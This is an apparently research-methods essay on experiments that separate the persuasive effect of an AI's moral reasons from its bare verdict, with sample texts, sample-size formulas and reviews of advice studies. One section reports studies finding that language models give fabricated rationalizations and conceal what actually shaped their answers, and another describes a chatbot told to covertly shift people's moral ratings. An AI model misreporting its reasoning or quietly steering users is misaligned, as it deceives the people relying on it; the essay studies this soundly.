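The verdict-only text for the laptop can be a single sentence saying the AI concluded that the seller should sell to the uncle. It should not say "keep the promise", although that is the natural wording, because the promise is a reason to sell to him. Landes and colleagues made this mistake in their advice without reasons, which recommended "the choice where you sell the laptop for more money" and so included the main argument for that choice.

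A one-sentence verdict is also much shorter than a list of reasons, and people who read more spend longer thinking about the case. Neutral filler can make up the difference, but the filler Landes and colleagues used repeated the two prices. Filler that mentions both buyers but not the money or the promise is safer. Adding the same filler to the unaided condition also helps, because any effect it has will then be present in both N and V, and V − N will still isolate the verdict.

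| Condition | Text after the dilemma |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The case concerns a seller with an old laptop and two people who would each like to buy it. One is the seller's uncle, and the other is a stranger whom the seller has found online. |
| Reasons-only | An AI system raised these points about the case. The seller has already given the uncle their word. The uncle may have stopped looking for another laptop. The stranger would pay the seller an extra $100. The uncle could probably find a similar laptop elsewhere. |
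| Verdict-only | The text from the unaided condition, followed by: An AI system concluded that the seller should sell the laptop to the uncle. |
| Combined | The text from the reasons-only condition, followed by: An AI system concluded that the seller should sell the laptop to the uncle. |

The filler and the four points are both 36 words long. The verdict sentence is the same wherever it appears, so B and R differ only by that sentence.

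Using the same sentence throughout also keeps the stated confidence the same. Landes and colleagues began their advice without reasons with "I recommend", but in their advice with absurd reasons they called the option "definitely the best option". The word "definitely" could explain some of the difference between those groups. A verdict on its own may also sound surer than one that follows a balanced list of reasons, and wording can't entirely prevent that.

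The source's description needs the same care. In their first study, Landes and colleagues introduced GPT-4o as OpenAI's "flagship" model, a word that encourages deference. A phrase like that should appear in every condition that mentions the AI or in none. The reasons-only text also has to mention the AI. Otherwise, participants would learn that an AI was involved only when they saw its verdict, and B − R would include the effect of learning that.

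A useful extra control is to give empty reasons, which have the form of an argument but no content, such as "because, all things considered, this is the more appropriate choice in the circumstances". If a verdict with empty reasons moves people more than a bare verdict, the presence of a justification is itself a cue. Absurd reasons, like the sentient laptops that turned participants against the advice, show whether people are reading, but they also give people grounds to distrust the adviser, so they are a poor substitute for giving no reasons. Both controls need a verdict, because an empty reason by itself doesn't support one.

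No control can stop readers from thinking of their own reasons. Most people who are told to sell to the uncle will think of the promise on their own. They may also think of reasons the AI never gave, since Machidon and colleagues found that people and language models often reach the same verdict for different reasons. V − N therefore includes the effect of any reasons that the verdict brings to mind.

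### Swapping the verdict without deception

A verdict swap needs a second version of the verdict sentence, in which an AI recommends the stranger. A researcher can get one quickly by making it up or by instructing an AI to argue for that side. Landes and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for both options, so we can't tell from their texts which one it would have recommended if asked. They recruited people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception. A researcher could instead tell participants that the AI was assigned a side, but then they would have no AI verdict to defer to.

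Researchers can solve the problem by using cases on which AI systems really disagree. Madur's five models split on 21 of the 100 scenarios, typically by three to two or four to one. In such a case, a researcher can truthfully tell one group that "an AI system concluded that the seller should sell the laptop to the uncle" and another that an AI system concluded the opposite. The texts should not name the two systems, because participants' opinions of the companies behind them would be mixed up with the effect of the swap. The researcher can name the systems afterwards and explain that they disagreed.

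Fewer cases will qualify than one would expect from those numbers. Some models appear to disagree only because a model's verdict is unstable, so each model has to pass the stability check separately, and the models must reach opposite verdicts. When Madur switched on the reasoning mode, the average number of model pairs that agreed on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, so some of the disagreement depended on that setting. A four-to-one split is also a problem, because telling people only the dissenter's verdict would be accurate but misleading. Cases that divide AI systems are also likely to be close calls for people, who may follow advice on them more readily than on other cases.

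The two-sided list makes it easier to swap the verdict without changing the reasons. If both systems' lists contain the same four points, the two combined texts can differ in a single word, "uncle" or "stranger". Swapping each system's own one-sided case would change the reasons along with the verdict.

Park and colleagues started with 200 everyday dilemmas and had two language models identify the values in conflict. Only 18 dilemmas had clearly opposed values and passed the other checks, and participants saw eight of them. For each dilemma, GPT-5.5 wrote four replies, one for every pairing of two recommended options with two values. They told it to argue from the assigned value throughout without naming it, and to leave out the closing recommendation, which the study's software added as a separate line.

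The 42 annotators who checked the replies did not know what each one was meant to convey. They identified the recommended option 98% of the time and the value behind it 94% of the time. But when they compared two replies that recommended the same option based on different values, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5 on average. People can evidently recognise the value behind an argument and still find it much like another argument for the same conclusion.

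This method is a good model for combined texts. Removing the closing line would not make a reply reasons-only, because each reply argues openly for its option. The experiment also does not show whether reasons or verdicts change people's minds. Its 121 participants only chose between advisers, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether the participants' own views of the dilemmas changed.

Even the preference for an adviser with the right reasons but the opposite decision weakened when participants picked advisers for new tasks, which included drafting messages and acting on their behalf. The balance shifted by 12.9 points towards the adviser that matched their values in both reasons and decision. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time for consulting and 38% of the time for letting the AI act.

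### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The considerations an AI offers may not be what produced its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) altered the labels on material that language models were judging and found that the models frequently wrote explanations that rationalized the outcome. The experiments covered only the judging of summaries and were reported without confidence intervals. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted a reason in a model's thinking for leaving something out of its answer, then asked the model why it had left it out. It counted the reply as honest disclosure if the model cited the planted reason, and as fabrication or evasion if it did not. It concluded that the reasoning affects the answer but that models won't disclose this.

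Kasat and colleagues found some evidence in moral dilemmas too, by comparing the arguments models gave with the actions they chose. The two mostly matched, but a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-principled arguments for actions that fit a lower stage of Kohlberg's scale. This evidence is weaker than an experiment in which researchers plant a cause and check whether the explanation mentions it, because it is debatable whether an action has a stage.

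None of this matters to the question of whether people weigh reasons or defer. The uncle may have stopped looking for another laptop even if that didn't influence the AI, and readers can judge how much his stopping counts.

Whether the stated reasons are the AI's actual grounds matters when a researcher wants to draw a conclusion about the AI. People persuaded by the reasons-only text agree with the considerations on the page, which may not be the ones that led the AI to its verdict. It also matters when the verdict moves people who have already read the reasons (B − R). Their shift could be justified because the AI may have considered more than it listed, but not if the unlisted factor was the order in which the prompt mentioned the two buyers.

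As a partial check, the researcher can tell the AI that the uncle is still looking at other laptops and ask the question another 60 times. If support for the uncle drops from 57 answers to 20, the verdict depended partly on the thought that he had stopped looking. If it stays at 57, that thought probably wasn't needed, perhaps because the promise was enough without it.

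## Choosing the order, the measures and the number of participants

Researchers can give the four texts to four separate groups or show one group the AI's answer in stages. In a staged design, participants judge the laptop case unaided, again after reading the reasons, and a third time after reading the verdict. Much research on AI advice uses a shorter version, described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), in which people make a prediction, see the AI's advice and make a final decision.

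### Separate groups or stages

A staged design shows who changed their mind and when. If Tom chooses the stranger twice and switches to the uncle only after seeing the verdict, the researcher knows that the reasons alone did not change his choice. Comparing separate groups gives only averages, in which people who move in opposite directions cancel out.

A study run in stages also needs fewer participants, because comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation between people. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study needs about 1,000 people if it measures everyone once, but 200 to 600 if it measures them before and after, according to Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*.

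The drawback of a staged design is that participants have an earlier answer to defend. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* explains that people tend to stick with a previous decision, to like an option more once they have chosen it, and to pay less attention to information that conflicts with their first impression. People are also reluctant to revise numerical estimates. Across the 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, they moved their estimates only 39% of the way towards the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* discusses one proposed explanation, that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Showing participants the AI's reasons removes that obstacle, but they may still stick with their first answer.

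To measure how much a first answer affects later ones, Jordan and colleagues ran six political experiments on each of three samples, 13,163 Americans in all, and randomly assigned people to answer once or repeatedly. The effect was smaller with repeated answers in 16 of the 18 comparisons, typically by about a fifth. They still recommend repeated measures for most purposes, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the loss in effect size. That advice is less reassuring here because, if an earlier answer shrinks R − N, the reasons look weaker than they are and agreement can look verdict-dependent when it isn't.

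An AI's answer may also have less influence on people who have already committed to an answer of their own. When Cohen and colleagues revealed the AI's answer in stages, accuracy on the shape puzzles rose by 13 percentage points. They then gave similar puzzles to separate groups of 20, who scored 24.6% without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, a difference of about 29 to 36 points. The puzzles and the AI's accuracy differed between the two studies, so commitment can't fully explain the smaller gain in the staged study. But in that study, each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI.

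Stages also make the purpose of the study easy to guess. Somebody who answers the same question three times, with new advice before each repeat, will realise that the researcher wants to know whether the advice changes their answer. Some people will change it to oblige the researcher, and others will keep it to prove their independence.

Everyone in this staged design reads the reasons before the verdict, so the design can estimate R − N and B − R, but not V − N or B − V.

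### Answers that change on their own

Some participants in a staged study will change their answers even if the advice has no effect on them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, twice, about a week apart. The characters' names were changed the second time so that people would be less likely to remember the dilemmas. On average, 14% crossed to the other side of the scale, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma.

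Most of these people had not found better reasons. When they answered a third time, those who had switched before were more likely to switch again. Less than a fifth of the switches came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds.

People's moral judgments are least stable on controversial cases, which are the kind a study of advice needs. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants hardly ever changed their answers on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult.

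A researcher can easily mistake this churn for persuasion. Suppose the AI chooses the uncle, and so do 40 of 100 people answering unaided. When they answer again without reading any advice, 7 switch in each direction, so the total is still 40. But 7 of the 60 people who first disagreed with the AI (12%) now agree with it. If 15 of 60 switch to the AI's view after reading the reasons, the reasons probably account for only about 8 of them.

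A staged study therefore needs a retest group, which judges the case twice with nothing from the AI in between. Tamura and colleagues had no such group, and 37% of their participants changed sides on the footbridge dilemma. Only 10% of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants did so over a week. This suggests that ordinary instability in people's judgments explains a minor part of Tamura's figure, though the two studies used different scales.

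### Combining the two designs

Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the first round of a repeated-measures experiment is still a valid experiment on separate groups. A researcher can therefore randomly assign people to different starting points and reveal the rest of the AI's answer afterwards.

| Group | People | First judgment | Second judgment | Third judgment |
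|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | 390 | Unaided | Unaided again | None |
| Staged | 390 | Unaided | With reasons | With reasons and verdict |
| Reasons first | 780 | With reasons | With reasons and verdict | None |
| Verdict first | 780 | With verdict | With reasons and verdict | None |
| Full answer | 780 | With reasons and verdict | None | None |

The main analysis uses only first judgments, when participants have no earlier answer to defend. The retest and staged groups together supply N, and the other three groups supply R, V and B. Participants should not know that they will be asked the same question again, since people who expect more information may hold back. Telling them that the study has several parts is enough.

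At the second judgment, the staged group has read the reasons and the retest group has not, so the difference between them is the effect of reasons on people who have already answered. Comparing the staged group's second judgment with the reasons-first group's first judgment measures the effect of having answered before, since both groups have read the same text by then.

### Choice, slider, confidence and explanation

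The main measure should be a choice between selling to the uncle and selling to the stranger, because N, R, V and B are percentages of people. A choice won't show when someone moves a long way but still disagrees with the AI, for example by going from strongly favouring the stranger to barely favouring the stranger. A slider after the choice will record that movement, but a group's average on the slider can shift by several points without anybody reaching a different conclusion.

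Confidence is worth measuring because a verdict may make people who already agreed with it more certain without changing their choice. But high confidence is not evidence that someone weighed the reasons, since Tom may be very confident because he thinks the AI knows best.

Participants can also write a sentence or two about what decided the matter. They should do this only after making their choices, and the unaided group should do it too. Raters who don't know each writer's condition can then record which considerations appear. If 5% of unaided participants and 35% of reasons-only participants mention that the uncle may have stopped looking for a laptop, the text has evidently brought the point to mind, though this doesn't show that the point changed anyone's judgment.

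These accounts need the same caution as any self-report. In the survey experiment in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, many participants did not notice that the researchers had reversed their answers to moral questions. An admission such as "the AI seemed to know" deserves more weight than a respectable argument, because people have less incentive to invent it.

### Two transfer cases

In a transfer case, participants have to use a reason rather than report it. The most specific reason in the laptop advice is that the uncle may have stopped looking for another laptop because he was counting on this one. Two new cases, shown without AI help, can test whether participants apply that reason where it is relevant.

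- In the promised-bicycle case, a seller agrees to sell a bicycle to a stranger for $150. Counting on this, the stranger turns down another bicycle. The seller's aunt then offers $225.
- In the unpromised-bicycle case, a seller's aunt says she might pay $150 for a bicycle, but she is still looking at others and nothing is settled. A stranger then offers $225.

The reason favours the stranger in the promised-bicycle case. It doesn't apply in the unpromised-bicycle case, where family feeling is almost the only thing to weigh against the extra $75. Because the relative is no longer always the person who was promised something, participants with different habits give different pairs of answers.

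| What the participant does | Promised bicycle | Unpromised bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the reason | Stranger | Stranger |
| Sides with family | Aunt | Aunt |
| Favours whoever asked first | Stranger | Aunt |
| Takes the most money | Aunt | Stranger |

One person's answers are weak evidence, because someone can understand the reason and still favour the aunt out of affection, so the researcher should compare groups. Suppose 60% of the unaided group sell the promised bicycle to the stranger and 35% sell the unpromised one to the aunt. If the corresponding figures for the reasons-only group are 72% and 35%, its members have applied the reason only where it fits. If the figures for the verdict-only group are 54% and 43%, its members seem to have picked up a preference for relatives.

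In the combined design, participants who will see more of the AI's answer should judge the bicycles last, so that the bicycle cases can't influence their later judgments of the laptop. But by then the reasons-first and verdict-first groups have seen the whole answer. For a clean transfer test, a researcher has to stop some people in each group after their first judgment and show them the bicycles then.

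Half the participants should see one bicycle case first and half the other, since anyone who sees both may notice what has changed. A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because Ruth might have been moved by her uncle's position without recognising that the stranger with the bicycle is in the same position. Comparing transfer across conditions can still help separate rival explanations of why people agree only when they are given the verdict.

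### Asking again two weeks later

Some researchers test participants again later to see whether an effect lasts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot was told to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5 by bringing up considerations on one side, without stating which way it was pushing. After rating each of the other four acts, participants chatted with it about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated every act again straight afterwards, and 47 did so once more about two weeks later.

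When the chatbot pushed for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it pushed for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though those figures come from only 26 people. The standardised effects were larger at the follow-up, and Teng and colleagues say the influence strengthened.

The evidence for strengthening is poor. Neither change between the immediate and later ratings was close to significant. Over the same two weeks, ratings of acts that people had not discussed fell by 0.17, the same amount as the ratings that the chatbot had lowered.

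The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by looking separately at undiscussed acts that people had rated above 5. These ratings did not change significantly within the session, so the chatbot's immediate effect looks real. But they had fallen significantly by the follow-up, so some of the two-week change in the discussed acts would probably have happened without the chatbot.

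This study comes closer to a reasons-only condition than the experiments on moral advice described earlier, because the chatbot raised considerations and was told not to state a conclusion. But participants could have guessed the intended conclusion from one-sided questions. They found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people were unaware of the influence. Those ratings don't show whether participants guessed which conclusion the chatbot was meant to support. The study also had no verdict-only condition.

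Even a clearly lasting effect would not prove that the reasons caused it. If Tom still chooses the uncle after two weeks, he may be remembering the AI's recommendation or repeating his own last answer. Teng and colleagues cite earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions lasted no more than three days, and suggest that an AI's tailored arguments could explain a longer effect. But nobody has shown that deference to an AI fades as fast as conformity to other people. An effect that fades would not prove deference either, since Ruth could forget the point about her uncle and drift back towards the $300.

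A delayed measure is more informative when every condition has one. If the effect of a bare verdict disappeared within two weeks while the effect of the reasons lasted, that would be some evidence that verdicts and reasons work differently. This comparison requires some participants in each condition to see nothing more from the AI before the follow-up. A new transfer case would make it harder to succeed by remembering an old answer.

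Researchers also have to allow for people who don't come back. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people but could analyze only 288 a week later, because the rest had dropped out or failed attention checks. At that rate, researchers who need 390 people in a group at the follow-up must start with about 620.

### How many participants

The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. If there is no real difference between two groups, the study will wrongly report one 5% of the time. If there is a real difference of the size that the researcher planned for, the study will detect it 80% of the time. For two percentages written as proportions, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

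n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference between 45% and 55% takes 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390 people per group. Smaller differences require many more people. Detecting the 5-point gap between N and R in the invented study where agreement came mainly from the verdict would take about 1,530 per group.

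An interaction has twice the sampling variance of a simple difference. Detecting an interaction of 10 points when the percentages are near 50% takes 7.84 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or about 780 people per group. Four conditions would need 3,120 people in total, compared with a total of 780 for the simple comparison. An interaction of 20 points would need about 195 people per group.

Asking participants for a first answer on the slider can reduce these numbers, but not always by much. If people's first and second answers correlate at r, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found an average correlation of 0.66 over a week, which would cut the sample by 44%. But if having answered before also shrinks the effect by a fifth, that alone would increase the required sample by 56%, leaving a net reduction of only about 12%. The correlation is probably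 higher within a single session, so the reduction should be larger.

### Showing that two conditions are equal

To call agreement verdict-dependent, a researcher has to show that R is no higher than N. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough. With 100 people per group, agreement rates of 40% unaided and 50% with reasons only are not significantly different (p is about 0.15). The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 24, so the reasons could have had no effect or could have persuaded many people.

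Liu and Zhang show that a standard test can miss a large distortion caused by one question affecting answers to the next. They used data from a survey in which 453 people rated government spending on both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", in random order. The wording changed answers by 0.28 points on a three-point scale, and the test found no significant sign of such a distortion in this result. Liu and Zhang then created one by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. The test still found nothing significant, although the distortion was now about 70% as large as the effect of the wording.

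To show equality, the researcher first chooses a margin, meaning the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The two conditions count as equal if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within the margin. This is equivalent to two tests at the 5% level, one for each end. If both percentages are near 50% and there is truly no difference, the number of people needed per group for a margin of 5 points is:

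n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,700

Even this sample size is based on an assumed true difference of zero. If the reasons raise agreement by 2 points, a study of this size will establish equality only about 54% of the time.

Verdict-dependence requires only that the reasons do not raise agreement, so the researcher can test just the upper limit, which takes about 1,240 participants per group. The combined design, with 780 participants per condition, is too small for either test with a margin of 5 points. It could establish equality only within about 7.5 points. Increasing the groups for N and R to 1,700 participants each, while keeping those for V and B at 780, would bring the total to 4,960.

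### What to fix in advance

A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make almost any small difference count as equality. The following decisions should be on record before the first participant arrives:

- the dilemma, the texts and the version of the AI that produced the verdict and reasons
- the main measure, its exact wording and the comparisons that matter most
- the number of people in each group and when recruitment will stop
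- the grounds for excluding people, based only on checks before the AI's text appears and not on what they later recall
- the scheme for coding written explanations and the predictions for the transfer cases
- the date of any follow-up and how the analysis will handle dropouts
- the margin, with a reason for its size
- the rule for calling agreement verdict-dependent, including which results will count as undecided.

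The margin should be small compared with the effect of the full AI answer. A margin of five points is reasonable if the full answer raises agreement by 25 points, but not if it raises agreement by 7.

A workable rule is to call agreement verdict-dependent if two conditions hold. The 95% interval for B − N must lie entirely above 10 points, so that the AI's full answer clearly matters, and the upper end of the 90% interval for R − N must be below 5 points. If the first condition holds but the interval for R − N includes 5, the result is undecided. If the first condition holds and the interval for R − N lies entirely above 5, agreement is not verdict-dependent.

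With 1,700 people per group, the invented result in which both the reasons and the verdict are needed would just pass, because R − N is 2 points and its 90% interval, about −0.8 to 4.8, stays within the margin. The invented result in which the verdict has most of the effect would be undecided, because R − N is 5 points and its interval runs from about 2.2 to 7.8. The reasons would have a real effect in that case, but it might be smaller than the margin.

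## Why agreement may appear only when the verdict is shown

Suppose a study of the laptop case finds that 40% of people side with the uncle unaided, 41% do so after reading only the AI's reasons, and 62% do so after reading both its reasons and its verdict. At least eight explanations fit these results, so they don't establish that people ignored the argument and took the AI's word. Most of the explanations involve some kind of deference, but in one the reasons do persuade people, and in another the researcher wrote a poor reasons-only text.

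The verdict-only condition already narrows the possible explanations. If only about 40% of people agree when they see the verdict alone, anyone who thinks people accept whatever an AI tells them has to explain why most did not.

### Trust in the source

Tom may think that the AI has better moral judgment than he does. In that case, its reasons alone don't move him because he can't tell from them which verdict it reached, and he adopts the verdict once he sees it. If his agreement depends on trust, the same verdict should have more effect when it comes from a source that people trust more. Researchers can test this by varying the source's credibility while keeping the text fixed.

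This kind of trust explains little, on the evidence so far. In the first two studies by Landes and colleagues, neither the supposed author nor AdviceAI's record changed how far people followed the advice, though both changed their opinion of the adviser. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (58 against 51 out of 100). On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the useless AdviceAI at −33 and the useful one at 38.

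In both studies the verdict came with reasons, which might have made up for a weak source. Krügel and colleagues avoided this problem by giving half of their groups a recommendation about the footbridge without reasons. Participants rated ChatGPT's moral authority below the moral advisor's (2.28 against 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6). Yet reversing the bare recommendation shifted opinion by almost as much for ChatGPT (54 points) as for the advisor (59 points). People evidently follow sources they don't much trust, though trust may add to the effect.

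### An answer that looks good enough

According to Landes and colleagues, people check moral advice much as they check the computer code or routine emails an AI writes when the result "just needs to work". They make sure it won't obviously backfire, but don't check carefully enough to form a view of whether it is right. Psychologists call people "cognitive misers" when they save mental effort in this way. On this account, reasons without a verdict don't change people's views because they give people no answer to accept.

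The account explains why AdviceAI's record didn't matter and why absurd reasons backfired. It also fits the rise in the useless AdviceAI's average quality rating, from −33 to about 0, after it gave sensible advice on the final dilemma. Participants seem to have judged it largely by its latest answer.

This account risks explaining any result. If people follow the advice, a researcher can say it was good enough, and if they don't, that it wasn't. The account would fit both Krügel's participants, who accepted bare advice, and those in the study by Venerina and colleagues, who dismissed it. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which answers should count as good enough, for example by asking separate raters to mark obvious faults.

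A sharper test would compare advice that has an obvious fault with advice that has a subtle one. Someone who only glances at the advice will reject a reason that cites fortune-telling squirrels but accept a sensible-sounding reason that doesn't apply to the case, such as keeping the trust of an uncle who has already released the seller from the deal. Someone who weighs the reasons should object to both. Until somebody runs that test, the "good enough" account has moderate support. It fits the everyday dilemmas better than the trust account does, but all the evidence for it comes from studies without a reasons-only condition.

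### Relief from a hard choice

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow moral advice because it gets them out of a painful decision. A dilemma forces a choice between two bad options, and any recommendation lets people stop deliberating. A list of reasons still leaves them to decide and may even prolong the struggle. If this is right, we should expect people to follow advice from almost anyone, whichever option it favors, and to follow it more readily when the choice is more painful.

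The first two predictions match the footbridge results. But Krügel and colleagues reached this explanation largely because neither arguments nor authority had made much difference. They did not measure distress, and with only one dilemma they could not test whether a more painful choice makes advice more influential. The earlier research they cite found that people seek advice more readily on difficult tasks, but not that they use it more.

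Relief is also a more plausible explanation for some dilemmas than for others. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, describe situations in which someone will get hurt whatever we do, or in which we cannot meet all our obligations. Deciding whether to push a stranger off a bridge is a choice of this kind. Deciding who gets an old laptop is unlikely to cause much distress, yet advice swayed people in that case too.

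Venerina and colleagues were not testing for relief, but they asked participants how they felt before and after judging the 18 dilemmas. Negative feelings rose and positive feelings fell, and neither change differed significantly between people who judged alone and people who first heard answers from an AI or a human group. If hearing an answer brought relief, those who heard one should have ended up in a better mood than those who judged alone. This is weak evidence against relief, because each group had only about 41 people and the answers went against common opinion, which may itself have been upsetting. One participant who heard the AI's justified answers did say that choosing would have been harder without them.

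### Difficulty in weighing the reasons

Someone who understands every consideration but can't tell how they balance may use the AI as Howell's "moral calculator". The reasons alone don't help because the person has trouble weighing them, and the verdict gives the result.

Difficulty in weighing differs from relief because the person wants to get the balance right and may not be upset. A researcher can separate the two by making a dilemma hard in different ways. In a painful version of the laptop case, the uncle needs the laptop to look for work and the seller needs the money for rent. In a complicated version, little is at stake but a dozen small considerations conflict. Relief should increase the verdict's influence in the painful version, and difficulty in weighing should increase it in the complicated one. People who can't do the weighing should also care whether the AI is good at it,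 whereas people who only want relief should not.

None of the experiments on moral advice varied how hard the considerations were to balance, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The closest evidence comes from the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people changed their answers more often on choices they found difficult. That suggests they struggled to balance the considerations, but it doesn't show that they would have adopted someone else's balance.

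### Seeing how the reasons fit together

The verdict can also help people understand the argument. Ruth might see the four points about the laptop as separate facts until she learns that the AI sided with her uncle. She then asks how the points could lead to that verdict, and realises that the promise matters more because her uncle has relied on it. She would still accept that reason even if the AI changed its verdict.

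Ruth is persuaded by the argument rather than deferring to the AI, but her answers would match Tom's in the unaided, reasons-only and combined conditions. A researcher who treats all verdict-dependent agreement as deference will therefore misclassify her.

This happens in logic, as when people worked out the marriage problem from a fragment of the argument. It may happen with moral questions too. One of Venerina's participants recalled thinking an act was "categorically wrong" until the AI pointed out that everyone involved was in the same position, so saving five people could be right. But this is one person's account, given afterwards.

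If people have gained an insight, they should be able to apply it to a new case, and the change should last. The opposite verdict should also persuade fewer people if the reasons fit it less well. Another test uses two AI systems that really disagree. The researcher shows participants the first system's verdict, then tells some of them that the second system disagrees. Tom should waver on hearing this, but Ruth has less cause to.

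*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* offers the best evidence so far on lasting change. In its first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a language model that argued from either deontology or utilitarianism, and judged each dilemma afterwards. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly their answers followed moral rules. Two weeks later, when they answered alone, they still differed by 0.53. The difference in utilitarian inclination fell less, from 0.98 to 0.73.

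The study interprets this as people having internalized the arguments. That may be right, but they judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and could have remembered their answers. The second experiment came closer to a transfer test, because 274 Americans also rated 11 proposed policies, such as compulsory organ donation. The deontological model made people more rule-minded, which was associated with less support for 10 of the policies. The utilitarian model made people more utilitarian, but this had no detectable effect on their support for any policy. The study attributes the first result to a reluctance to endorse change, which is different from applying a reason only where it fits. Neither experiment separated the models' conclusions from their arguments, so the results show that an AI's influence can last, but not whether insight produced it.

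### Judging the reasons by the verdict

People may also accept the verdict first and then approve of the reasons because those reasons support it. Someone who learns that the AI chose the uncle finds the point about the promise convincing, but would have found the extra $100 convincing if the AI had chosen the stranger. Either way, they can sincerely tell the researcher that the reasons persuaded them.

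Research on belief bias shows that a conclusion can strongly affect how people judge an argument. One example is the argument that all flowers have petals and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since things other than flowers might have petals, yet many people call the argument valid. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives the results of a classic experiment with arguments of this type.

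| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% accepted it | 46% accepted it |
| Invalid argument | 92% accepted it | 8% accepted it |

The bias also appears outside logic exercises. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites several studies in which people thought everyday arguments were better when the claims matched their own views. Stanley and colleagues found the same bias in moral dilemmas. Participants rated reasons for the option they had already chosen more favourably than reasons against it, and most kept their choice whichever reasons they read.

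Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that a believable conclusion made people readier to accept both valid and invalid arguments. It didn't usually make them worse at telling the two apart, although the table makes it look as though it does.

That finding suggests a way to distinguish this bias from insight. The researcher can give participants a strong reason and a weak one for each side and ask them to rate all four. If the AI's verdict raises the ratings of both reasons on its side, people are judging the reasons by the conclusion. If it raises only the strong one, the verdict has probably helped them see why that reason matters. If ratings start near the top of the scale, a ceiling effect could hide the difference.

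People will even defend a conclusion they never reached, a phenomenon called choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the original experiment, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, and people explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

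*Lifting the Veil of Morality* reports a similar trick with moral opinions. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate their agreement with 12 statements on a clipboard. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two of the statements, so someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor emails now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. Asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and 53% at least once argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer. People with strong opinions noticed more of the reversals, but even when the original rating was at the very end of the scale, nearly a third went unnoticed.

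These people believed that the conclusion was their own, though, whereas someone reading an AI's verdict knows that it isn't. Krügel and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a 0 to 6 scale). The advice was identical, and participants saw ChatGPT as having less authority. Krügel and colleagues infer that people who had followed a machine justified doing so by deciding that its advice made sense.

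A simpler explanation may be that people who doubt ChatGPT follow it only when its advice already seems plausible to them, which would raise the average rating among its followers. Across all participants, including those who rejected the advice, the ratings were much closer, at 3.95 and 3.76. Selective following would produce this pattern, but justification after the fact could too.

Strong evidence shows that people judge reasons by their conclusions, but this bias can't fully explain why people might agree only when they see the verdict. It explains why they praise the reasons, but not why they accept the verdict, unless they haven't yet decided and the verdict affects how they weigh the reasons. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less closely. Pairing the same reasons with a different verdict would show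 how much the ratings depend on the verdict.

### Pleasing the experimenter

Participants who read an AI's recommendation may suspect that the researcher hopes they will follow it, and some will do so to please the researcher. Participants who see only reasons, especially reasons on both sides, have less idea which answer the researcher wants. If this explains the agreement, the verdict's effect should shrink when people answer anonymously, or in a later survey that doesn't mention the AI.

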